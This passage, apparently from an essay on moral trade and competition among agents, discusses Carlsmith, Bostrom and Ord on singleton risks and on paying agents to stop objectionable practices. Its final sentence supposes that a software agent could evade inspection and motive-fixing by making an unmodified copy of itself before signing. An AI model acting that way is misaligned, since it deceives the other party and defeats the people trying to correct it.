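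Carlsmith was at least as worried about limiting competition as about competition itself. Limits could mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of agents, or restricting reproduction, technology and the settlement of space. He compared this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Even if such a policy were good in its ideal form, in practice it might be totalitarian, or might only protect incumbents from newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do. Bostrom likewise warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

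The danger is greater here because people would have to decide who counts as unscrupulous. Most agents are unconstrained in some respect, and the medieval Church thought moneylenders were. A world authority with the power to shrink any group whose morals it disliked could do much more harm than the group could. It would also attract agents with few scruples, since controlling it would be worth more than any profits from trade. Carlsmith recommended a mixture of control and freedom.

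### Paying agents to refrain

Constrained agents that cannot or will not use force could pay others to behave better. Ord describes a vegetarian who pays people to give up meat, which makes them better off and, in her view, improves the world. But such payments also transfer resources. Suppose A objects to B's lies and pays B 35 to turn down a job that would have earned it a profit of 30. B ends up 5 richer than if it had done the job. A is 35 poorer and gets nothing it can reinvest, such as a price list. In the growth model, this leaves A with a smaller share than buying the lie would have.

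Ord also points out that people may start doing something objectionable so that others will pay them to stop. He thinks this would not make things worse overall, because buyers would stop offering to pay once they believed the offers did more harm than good. But a buyer can easily see that one seller has stopped lying, and may take much longer to notice that the payments are helping sellers as a group to grow. These deals also require what Ord calls *counterfactual trust*, meaning that A has to believe B would have taken the job without the payment, which is difficult to check and impossible to write into a contract.

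Two kinds of moral trade avoid most of the transfer. In one of Ord's examples, a supporter of gun rights and a supporter of gun control plan to give $1,000 each to opposing campaigns, but agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Neither pays the other, so neither gains wealth at the other's expense. If B disliked something A does, A and B could make a similar deal in which each gives up a practice the other dislikes.

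The other option is to pay B to adopt A's rule permanently. The payment and everything B already owned would then belong to a constrained agent. If B had 100 and A paid it 35, the unconstrained would lose 100 and the constrained would gain 100, since the 35 only moves between two constrained agents. This could be the cheapest way to change the shares, but only if B cannot take the money and go back to lying. Ord suggests that both sides could deposit money that they would lose by breaking the deal, which might work for a year or two. A permanent change would need something stronger, such as the technologies Bostrom imagines for inspecting a mind and fixing its motives. Software might be easier to inspect than people, but B could make an unmodified copy of itself before signing.
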